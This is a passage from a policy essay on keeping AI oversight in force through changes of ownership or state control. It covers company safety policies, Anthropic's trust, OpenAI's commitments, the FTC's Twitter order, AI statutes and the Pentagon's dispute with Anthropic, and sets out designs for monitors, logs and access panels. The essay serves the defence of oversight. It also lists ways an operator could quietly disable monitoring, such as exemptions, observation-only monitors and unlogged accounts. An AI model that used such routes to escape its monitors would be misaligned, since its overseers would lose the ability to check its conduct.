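| Company policy | The leadership or the board | Days | Only if the buyer chooses to keep it |
| Charter or trust | Whoever holds the votes that the charter specifies | Weeks to years | Yes if the buyer takes over the company, no if it buys only the weights |
| Contract | Both parties together | Days, if they agree | Yes if the buyer takes over the company, otherwise only if it takes on the contract |
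| Agency or court order | The agency or court | Months to years | Usually, if the order names successors |
| Statute | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down | Usually a year or more | If the buyer fits the statute's definitions |

These times apply only to lawful changes. An operator can also ignore a rule, and then it matters how long someone else takes to enforce it. If a new owner cuts the invented company's review team from six to two, 80 alerts go unread every day, which adds up to 29,200 if enforcement takes a year.

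### A policy that its own authors rewrote

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

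Version 3.0 dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member argued against "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Those reasons may be good. If one company stops and the others don't, the world could end up with equally dangerous models from less careful developers. But a pledge to pause is meant for times when pausing is expensive, and this one lasted 29 months. Anthropic hadn't been sold or changed its chief executive, and largely the same people made the pledge and withdrew it. A buyer with no attachment to the pledge would therefore hardly hesitate to drop it.

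The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, which makes eight since 2023, or about one every four months. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but it means nobody should rely on a particular sentence of a policy still being there next year.

A successor would still find it somewhat harder to drop a published policy without outsiders noticing than an unpublished one. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy, often with the changes marked, so outsiders can see what it removed and ask why.

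### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company's charter is harder to change, because it can give votes to people whom the leadership doesn't control. Anthropic's charter does this through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a purpose trust, which is run to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. The original design had five trustees.

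The trust's main power is over the board. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, which it uses to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public. The trust's appointees became the majority earlier in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to replace directors until a majority was willing to do so.

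Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". When the company described the trust in 2023, trustees served one-year terms. A trustee who expects to need colleagues' votes every year might hesitate to oppose them, although short terms also let the others replace a trustee who has stopped paying attention.

Another share class gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A hostile buyer who acquired every ordinary share would have 49.9% of those votes and couldn't elect any director the founders opposed. This is very strong protection against a new owner, much stronger than the invented company has.

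It does less to constrain the founders. Critics raised a version of this problem before the shares were listed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted, citing an account of the trust by its lawyers, that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers. It also objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found the voting thresholds in the charter, obtained from the state of Delaware, but its author still had the same concerns. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust under the new structure.

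If he is right, the trust and the founders check each other only while the employees don't side with the founders. The rule for key holders groups people by who could ultimately give them orders, so employees belong with the management that hires and dismisses them. But Anthropic's staff hold strong views about safety and might refuse to side with the founders. Nobody can know how they would vote after a few years of turnover.

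#### After the founders leave

Unlike most companies, Anthropic has written rules for what happens when its founders leave. Libnanews' *Anthropic* summarises the final prospectus, published around the time the shares began trading on 19 November. The founders vote among themselves on how to use their joint 50.1%, with one vote each, so a decision normally takes four of the seven. If there is no majority, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company waits another 450 days and then takes back the special share without payment, about 18 months in total.

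The trust keeps its power to appoint directors after that, while ordinary shareholders elect the rest. According to a Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. On a board of nine where shareholders elected everyone, a buyer would need two annual elections to replace five directors. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the trust's shares, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

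All this governs who runs the company, so it protects a monitor's alert threshold only indirectly. The trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, but raising a threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would probably never reach the board. If the invented company had a similar trust, and its trustees heard about such a change after a month and needed another month to replace enough directors to reverse it, the monitor would have raised about 4,200 fewer alerts by then. A trust is useful for removing leaders who keep weakening the oversight, but the trustees need the log, the witnesses and the evaluators to find out that this is happening.

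### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it needed state officials' agreement to restructure its business. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California said they wouldn't oppose the plan, after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them.

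OpenAI's conditions on safety are more specific than anything in Anthropic's trust. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can review the company's safety practices and require changes, including halting the release of a model that the company's own rules would allow. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and can't be a director of the company. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

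Future leaders therefore can't abolish the committee without the knowledge of two state attorneys general, who can go to court. That makes the undertakings harder to undo than a policy. But attorneys general are elected or face other political pressure, and a later one might have little interest in a predecessor's deal with an AI company.

The committee's independence also depends on who sits on the board above it. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman had selected the current board and that nearly every Foundation director was also a director of the company. OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. Two directors could ask awkward questions, but the other Foundation directors could outvote them.

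Jesse Fried, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, told Fortune that the present directors were unlikely to do "anything crazy", but he worried about later ones. He said that anyone who designs such a structure has to imagine "successors who are not as congenial", and pointed to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

### Contracts, and the kind of sale

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. The companies mostly got along for about two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and the next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling the ice cream there. Ben & Jerry's sued, settled, and later sued again, alleging that Unilever had suppressed its political statements and removed Ben & Jerry's chief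 executive because of them.

The contract gave the independent board rights, but the owner controlled the money, the management and the sale of assets. An AI company's safety board would be in a similar position if its contract gave it authority over "safety" and left the buyer in control of the servers, budgets and staff. The contract should specify which systems the board can access and which changes need its signature.

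Whether a contract binds a new owner depends mostly on how the sale happens. If somebody buys the invented company's shares, the company continues to exist and its contracts with evaluators, witnesses and the keyserver remain in force. A merger usually transfers them to the surviving company. If the buyer purchases only the weights and some servers, it generally takes on only the contracts it agrees to. US courts make exceptions, for instance when the buyer is the old company under another name, but if an unrelated rival bought the weights, the evaluators' contracts could remain with a company that no longer has a model.

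The invented company could deal with this by promising its evaluators and its largest customers that it won't transfer the weights to anyone who hasn't signed the oversight agreement. The keyserver makes the promise easier to enforce, since its operator can withhold the key from a buyer who hasn't signed.

The parties to a binding contract can still agree to change it. An evaluator that wants to keep its access may accept worse terms from a new owner, and a customer may accept weaker monitoring for a lower price. A company that breaks the contract often only has to pay damages, and an evaluator can rarely show that losing access cost it much money. The contract should therefore state that a court can order the company to restore access, and it should give several parties with different interests the right to seek such an order.

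### The Twitter order after the sale

A public authority can enforce an order even if no contracting party is willing to sue. In May 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, obtained an order that bound Twitter and its successors. Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts and then used these for targeted advertising, which broke a 2011 order. It paid $150 million and accepted new terms for twenty years. These required it to run a detailed privacy and security programme, limit employees' access to users' data and have an outside assessor examine the programme every two years.

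Five months later Elon Musk bought the company, so the order had to work under an owner who hadn't negotiated it. He dismissed about half the staff. On 10 November 2022 the chief information security officer, chief privacy officer and chief compliance officer resigned. Former employees later testified that the departures had left no one responsible for parts of the privacy programme.

The outside assessor, Ernst & Young, withdrew in early 2023 before finishing its assessment. The company, since renamed X, blamed the FTC and asked a court to end or change the order, citing testimony by an Ernst & Young partner who had felt that FTC staff expected a negative report. The government denied trying to influence the result. Republicans in Congress also accused the agency of harassment for sending the company more than 350 demands for information within a few months. A magistrate judge rejected X's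 request in November 2023.

Twitter came closest to breaking the order in December 2022, when Musk invited several journalists to examine the company's internal records and told staff to give one of them full access to its systems. That access would probably have violated the order. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in February 2024 that long-serving security employees had kept the journalists out of the systems and had staff look up information for them instead.

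The safety effect survived, partly because the order gave those employees a legal reason to refuse. But it also depended on a handful of people who knew the order and were willing to disobey the owner. The order runs until 2042, and few of them will still be there by then. The FTC took 14 months to report publicly what had happened, which is far too slow for the invented company's four-hour or one-day limits.

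The assessor's departure is the easiest part to fix. An order for an AI company could require the regulator to appoint a replacement within, say, 30 days of a resignation, pay for the replacement from a deposit the company has already made, and publish the assessor's reasons for leaving. The order could also name the posts that must be filled for the oversight to operate and require the company to report any vacancy in them the same day.

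### What the statutes require

A statute applies even to companies that have never broken a rule, and a company can't negotiate an exemption. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models. Articles 12, 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or help run power grids. GovAI notes that many of the laws' ideas came from companies' own policies, including Anthropic's.

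| Law | Logs | Outside audits | Whistleblowers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No log of individual uses | Not required, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors | Protects staff who work on the gravest risks | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No log of individual uses | Not required | No protection of its own | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events, kept for at least six months | Required for some systems only | Protected under a general EU directive | Logs and oversight from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, whistleblowers from 2 August 2026 |

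SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. RAISE allows 72 hours. The penalty for a breach of SB 53 is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any such developer's yearly revenue.

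A Californian developer that quietly breaks its published framework now breaks the law. But it can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose the invented company's framework commits it to six reviewers, and a new owner amends that to two. The cut would be legal, and the public might not find out for a month. The requirement that outsiders learn of such a cut within a day would have to come from something other than this law.

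The EU's rules cover daily operation in more detail. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its use. Article 14 requires the system's designers to make effective human oversight possible, which includes letting a person override its output or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

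None of these articles requires an outside witness for the log, so an operator could comply while keeping the ability to rewrite it. The six-month minimum is also short. If the invented company secretly exempted a customer in January and an auditor heard about it in August, the January records might already have been lawfully deleted. Article 26 gives a regulator a stronger basis to act after a budget cut, because two people who face 120 alerts a day arguably lack the support they need. However, the invented company's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, in which case none of the three articles would apply to it.

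SB 53 and RAISE don't require audits. Two other California bills deal more with who may assess AI systems than with requiring developers to give assessors access. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

#### Whether the buyer inherits the duty

California's SB 53 applies to whoever trained a frontier model or began to. If a buyer acquires a developer's shares, the company remains the developer and its duties continue. If the buyer acquires only the weights and never trains them further, it could argue that it isn't a developer. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by treating anyone who acquired all the intellectual property rights in a model as its developer. Amendments in 2026 then made the act more like California's law.

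The EU AI Act attaches duties to roles. A buyer that uses a high-risk system has a user's duties from the first day, and under Article 25 a company that puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it also takes on the maker's duties. This is the better approach for oversight because the duties apply however the new operator came to be in charge.

#### Who is protected for speaking up

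A whistleblower is often the fastest way for outsiders to learn of a change, so it matters whom the law protects and whom they can tell. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee who made the report every month.

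At the invented company, this might protect the six reviewers but not most of the forty engineers. A reviewer who reported that the team had shrunk would also have to connect the cut to a catastrophe or to a breach of the act. The owner could avoid a breach by amending the framework before making the cut.

The list of people who may receive a report is just as narrow. It includes the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but no outside evaluators. An employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a secret exemption therefore can't rely on SB 53 for protection, and two of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October linked their dismissal to this kind of contact. Adding recognised evaluators to the list would be a small burden on companies, since they already allow these evaluators into their offices.

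The EU directive also covers contractors and former employees. If an employer punishes someone after they make a report, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

#### The voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. On paper the accord goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require an auditor. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it belongs at the top of the table with company policies, which a new owner can drop within days. It may be most useful as a draft for legislation, because a legislature that wanted to require outside auditors could point out that the largest developers had already agreed to have them.

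### When the state is the operator

The laws above constrain companies much more than they constrain governments. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. When a state uses a model, most of the remaining limits come from the supplier's contract and what the supplier has trained the model to refuse. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department disputed both kinds of limit.

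Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in 2025 and was the first such company to put models on the government's classified networks. According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began insisting in September 2025 that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

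Talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had mostly used for foreign adversaries. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

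#### The rulings and each side's case

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. She held that the statute applied only to an adversary who engages in sabotage or subversion, not to a company openly enforcing its contract. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive.

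The government's argument is about reliability in the field. The court noted that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in an operation overseas. In the opinion, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. There is also a democratic argument, that voters can remove a president but have no say over a supplier. The under secretary Emil Michael welcomed a ruling under which no private company would put its opinions into the chain of command.

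Anthropic replies that it never claimed a say in operations. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Dario Amodei saying that the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas", and reports his view that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The company also argues that the designation punished it for speaking publicly about safety. Judge Lin agreed that the department had violated its right to free speech, but the appeals court held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

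Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security. She thought Congress had meant to protect the government from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

The department surely has the right to buy elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms, but the designation also applied to other companies' work for the department. Her dissent therefore seems stronger on the scope of the penalty than on the government's freedom to choose its tools.

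On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors that the second designation stays in force until a court or the department changes it.

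Forethought's argument that a government can't unilaterally change a supplier's terms of service has held up in a narrow sense, since Anthropic kept its two restrictions. But the department could make the refusal very expensive, and a 180-day deadline set in early March would have run out before the appeals court ruled. The restrictions also didn't stop the government from looking for the same services elsewhere. Only a law could keep AI in general out of mass surveillance, because a contract can do so for only one company's model.

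#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. It stated that its models would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. The contract allows all lawful purposes and refers to existing laws and policies on these subjects. OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. It runs the model only in the cloud, never on the weapon or device, retains "full discretion" over its safeguards, and keeps employees with security clearances involved.

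These terms are better for oversight than a written ban in one respect. An operator who controls the servers can update the monitor and notice misuse, while a supplier who has handed over a copy of the model has only the contract to rely on. OpenAI's description doesn't cover what its staff would do if they saw a forbidden use that the government's lawyers considered legal.

The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI. If training Claude to refuse requests counts as manipulating a product, a later secretary could argue that using a classifier to block a military user's request does too. OpenAI may never face that argument, since the department knew about the safeguards when it accepted the company's terms. But the next secretary could object to them, and the ruling gives that secretary a way to apply pressure that didn't clearly exist before.

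#### Inspectors general

A government can also restrain itself with internal watchdogs. US federal departments have inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse and can see almost any record. In 2022, Congress tightened the rules on dismissing them. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, with immediate effect. Eight of them sued. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had been unlawful, but she refused to reinstate the eight, reasoning that the president could give Congress the required 30 days' notice and then dismiss them again.

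The administration argues that the Constitution lets a president remove senior executive branch officials and that Congress can't take this power away. Even if that argument is right, the outcome matters for oversight, because the statute was clear and the judge agreed that the president had broken it, yet the watchdogs did not get their jobs back. If the invented company's reviewers had been cut for as long as that lawsuit took, about 19,400 alerts would have gone unread before the ruling.

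A law on AI oversight could be written so that officials gain nothing by breaking it. It could make any dismissal ineffective until the notice period ends and require the watchdog's accounts to stay open until then. An outside party, such as the witness or the body that runs the keyserver, would have to control those accounts, because an official who can dismiss the watchdog can usually also have them disabled.

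## Preventing misuse of the oversight system by those who control it

Features that make oversight hard to weaken also help whoever takes control of it. If the invented company keeps its log for six months, a new owner or a state that takes over gets records of about 1.8 billion calls on the first day. Employees who see the takeover coming can't quietly destroy the records, because the witnesses and second copies exist to prevent that. Whoever takes over also gets the monitor, which could search for criticism of the government as easily as for cyberattacks.

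### Logs and filters in the wrong hands

Governments already ask AI companies for conversations. Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts* reports that OpenAI received 75 such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It also cites a Washington Post count of 12 court cases in two years that used chatbot conversations. Eleftheria Online's *Οι «εξομολογήσεις» μας στα chatbots δεν είναι τόσο ιδιωτικές όσο νομίζουμε* points out that investigators often found these conversations on the users' own devices. Limits on company logs would not have kept those conversations private.

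Companies also report users to the police on their own initiative. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* describes a Florida woman who faces charges after Anthropic's system flagged her conversations for human review and the company contacted the police. OpenAI has been criticised for not alerting the police about the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose account it had banned, and Sam Altman later apologised.

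Most people would want a company to report a planned shooting. But a government that wanted the names of people organising a protest could use the same monitor, review queue and police contact, with only a change to the list of things to flag.

Filters can suppress lawful speech, and a small edit may be enough. A single sentence told Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. An outside body could test for this by sending the invented company's model 1,000 pairs of requests that differ only in which politician they mention. If the model normally refuses 10 requests about each politician and one day refuses 40 about one of them, the gap of 30 is about four times what chance would produce. The test can't detect a monitor that answers normally and secretly flags the user. To detect such a monitor, an auditor has to read its rules and use attestation to confirm that the servers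 are running them.

### A contact-tracing system that police could search

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones and tokens recorded nearby devices and deleted the records after 25 days. The government said it would use the data only for contact tracing.

In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, the minister of state Desmond Tan told parliament that police could demand the data under the general code of criminal procedure. They had already done so in a murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given the assurance, admitted he hadn't thought of the code at the time.

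The programme kept data only briefly and stored most of it on users' own devices, but no law limiting the data's use overrode the general powers of the police until February 2021, when Parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime. A duty to announce any new use before the first search would also have helped, because users would have known about the police's access before the murder investigation relied on it.

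An AI company's promise to use logs only for safety may bind its staff, but it doesn't override a warrant. Spreading decryption keys among people in several countries would make a demand for the logs harder to enforce, though it would also obstruct legitimate investigations. Without that measure, the logs are protected from other uses only if a law restricts their use or the company doesn't hold their text.

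### Appointing allies as overseers

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends stronger outside oversight of AI companies. In a reply, one reader raised a cynical possibility, without predicting it. Leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies to supervise or run the companies, and take action against people they dislike, thereby ensuring that any coup came from their own side. The reader added that belief in the risk might even lead them to speed up the AI race with China.

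Another reader agreed that fear of a rival's coup can make people want more power, but noted that only one person or a small group can succeed in taking it. Almost everyone who tries will fail, so most leaders should prefer limits that bind all of them. This reasoning holds only if leaders judge their chances realistically, and people who already hold high office may not.

The reader gave no actual case to support the cynical argument about motives. Still, a government that can dismiss about 17 inspectors general by email can also fill the vacancies with friends, so an oversight design shouldn't rely on the good character of whoever makes the appointments. Dividing the appointments among several bodies helps, as with the key holders, and so does limiting each overseer's powers. An overseer who can only block a change or publish a warning is much less useful to a plotter than one who can read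 any conversation.

Leaders could also leave posts empty. When someone asks to read the log, an empty seat should count as a refusal, because a delayed investigation is usually less harmful than an unapproved search. But this rule lets leaders block investigations by appointing nobody, so an outside body should fill any seat that stays vacant for 30 days.

### Limiting who can read the log

Anthropic keeps requests and replies for its most capable models for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Eligible organisations can also add their own encryption keys and receive a record of who looked at their data. These rules protect well against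 a curious reviewer, but less well against Anthropic's leadership, which can approve different reviewers.

The company could collect less data. OpenAI's service for detecting misuse across a customer's calls leaves the text on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's keys, so an appeal depends on what the customer chooses to share. The service is for eligible business customers, but a government's critics are more likely to use personal accounts, where OpenAI keeps conversations until the user deletes them.

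An alert can expose a customer even when the text that triggered it is hidden. If a captured company added "political organising" to the detector's categories, an alert with that label and a customer's name could be enough for the police to act on. The categories should therefore be public and go through the same approval as the monitor's threshold, although a detailed list would help some people evade detection.

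#### Shorter retention

If the invented company kept the text of calls for 30 days instead of six months, a new owner would find the text of 300 million calls instead of 1.8 billion. The tamper-evident log would still work, because a Merkle tree needs only the hashes. The company could delete each call's text after 30 days and keep the call's hash, number, score and monitor version for a year. It should add a long random value to each call before hashing and delete that value with the text. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short request and check it against the hash.

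Deletion also has to reach every copy. One way to do this is to encrypt each day's calls with a separate key, split that key among five people so that any three can use it, and have them destroy their shares after 30 days. Even if two of them secretly keep their shares, nobody can read the old calls.

Exemptions make investigations harder. If an auditor learns of one months later, the remaining records can show when it began and how many calls it covered, but not what the customer asked.

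#### Decryption that leaves a public trace

A quorum can be required for reading records as well as for making changes. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) analyses a system called transparent decryption, in which several trustees each hold part of a key. Someone who wants to decrypt a record must first enter the request in a tamper-evident log. Each trustee's software then checks proofs that the request is in the log and that the log extends the last version it checked. If both proofs are valid, the software performs its part of the decryption, so nobody has to assemble the whole key as they would in basic secret sharing.

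The people whose data is in the system can inspect the log. If somebody denies them access or the log's proofs fail, they should assume that their data has been read. Cheval and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that anyone who can access and verify the log will find the request behind any decryption of their data. This result assumes that the trustees follow the protocol. If any three of five trustees can decrypt the data, three dishonest ones can do so without creating a log entry. The software doesn't judge whether a search is justified, so people still have to.

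A public entry could warn a suspect, so the details may have to stay secret for a while. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, by Frankle, Park and colleagues, addresses this conflict in US surveillance orders. According to New Electronics' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*, officials using their system, AUDIT, post a binding promise on a public ledger to reveal each secret request later. At the invented company, the promise could be a hash of the request and a random number. When the company later publishes both, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed the request.

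Recording officials' promises to unseal records in a ledger is useful because temporary secrecy often becomes permanent. According to the researchers, as cited in a news report reposted by Whitridge, courts seal many orders temporarily, but judges and prosecutors often don't return to unseal them. A ledger can't force an official to open a record, but it shows which records are overdue. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) describes a related system in which auditors can see every police request for data and individuals can see requests about themselves.

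Another option is to make each search expensive. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) discusses a scheme by Wright and Varia in which investigators must pay for a large amount of computing to break the encryption. If opening one account cost $1,000, four searches a day would cost $4,000 a day, while opening 100,000 accounts would cost $100 million. That would deter mass surveillance, but it would not deter a state from reading one journalist's conversations.

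#### Separate bodies for rules and data

Whoever decides what the monitor may look for shouldn't also be able to read what it finds. The invented company could leave changes to the monitor with its five key holders and give a different panel of five control over reading the log. A new owner who wanted to hunt for critics would then have to control a quorum of both groups. But the company would have to fill ten posts instead of five, and the key holders would have to judge proposed rules from summaries rather than the conversations themselves.

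These limits protect only stored records. The model and the monitor have to process each call as readable text, so an operator who can copy live traffic doesn't need the log. Preventing this requires attested servers, like Apple's, that have no means of exporting the text.

### One search from application to review

Suppose the monitor flags a call in which a user asks how to get past a hospital's login system. One of the six reviewers can open that call without approval. The user might be an attacker or a security tester, and the reviewer wants to read the account's other calls to find out.

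1. The reviewer enters the alert number, the account, the suspected breach and the dates wanted, which are the last 30 days, or 9,000 calls. The form accepts only an account with an alert, so nobody can search for every user who mentioned a certain name.
2. The panel considers the request. One member thinks that a week is enough, and three of the five approve seven days, or 2,100 calls.
3. The software adds a hash of the request to the witnessed log. The public can see the date, the category "cybersecurity" and the number of accounts, but not which account it is.
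4. The three members' machines check the log and decrypt those 2,100 calls.
5. The reviewer finds the hospital's written permission for a security test, records the reason for closing the case and loses access at the end of the day.
6. After 90 days the company reveals the request and tells the customer, who can complain to an outside body. Keeping it secret for longer takes another vote and a new end date.
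7. The outside body re-examines a random fifth of each month's searches.

If the company makes four such searches a day and each takes three panel members ten minutes, the members spend a combined two hours a day on them. Applying the procedure to all 120 alerts would take 60 hours, so the reviewer can open the flagged call without the panel's approval. In an urgent case, one panel member could approve a search limited to one account and one day of calls, and the full panel would review it the next morning.

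The monthly check is good at catching repeated improper searches. If six of the month's 120 searches were improper, a sample of 24 would include at least one about 75% of the time. A single search aimed at one critic has only a 20% chance of being sampled, so the notice to the customer matters more in that case. But for a business account, the notice goes to the employer, and the employee whose questions the reviewer read may never hear about it.

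### Changing a rule that is wrong or outdated

A protected rule can still be harmful. Suppose the monitor blocks all requests to analyse malicious software, including 2,000 a day from people who defend computer networks. The log, the witnesses and the attestation would all show that the rule is working as written. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* argues that transparency has an advantage over compliance checks because outsiders can use the records to challenge a harmful rule even when the system enforces it correctly.

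A lawful successor should be able to change an oversight rule, even in ways the founders would have hated, but should not be able to leave a rule in place and secretly stop applying it. To change a rule openly, the successor revises the published text before the change takes effect and names the person responsible. A successor could secretly suspend a rule by exempting an account from it, switching a monitor to observation only, or using an account that nobody logs. For example, if a new owner publishes a plan to cut the review team from six people to two, outsiders can object or stop using the service. They would have no reason to do either if the owner made the cut secretly while the published rules still called for six reviewers.

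OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for some models. Under one version, it stores the customer's content in encrypted form, and no human reviews it unless the law requires it. Under another, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag, in order to investigate or prevent severe risks. Either way, OpenAI must notify the customer in writing in advance, but the notice could come only a day before the change, and OpenAI doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

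The invented company could combine several procedures for changing rules:

| Procedure | How it would work | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | A change takes effect 14 days after publication | Outsiders can object before the change does harm | The rule on malicious software wrongly blocks another 28,000 requests |
| Expiry date | An exemption ends after 90 days unless the key holders renew it | Temporary measures don't become permanent by neglect | Staff spend time renewing exemptions that are still needed |
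| Supermajority | Four of the five key holders must agree | A bare majority can't remove a basic protection | Two holders can keep a bad rule in place indefinitely |
| Emergency change | One key holder can act at once, but the change lapses after a day unless three confirm it | The company can respond to an attack | Leaders can declare a new emergency every morning |

Expiry dates suit permissions better than protections. If the duty to log every call expired each year, its opponents could end it by skipping the renewal vote. A supermajority requirement favours existing rules, so the company should reserve it for a few provisions, such as who appoints the key holders, and let three of five change the rest after the notice period. To prevent repeated emergency changes, the procedure could require three approvals to reintroduce a lapsed change within 30 days.

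The argument for letting staff tighten controls more easily than loosen them doesn't apply to surveillance. Adding a category to the monitor or letting more people read the log also looks like tightening, but it reduces users' privacy. In an emergency, a new filter could start immediately and expire after a day, but wider access to stored conversations should always require the panel's approval first, because the loss of privacy can't be reversed once someone has read them.

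### Where safety and privacy conflict

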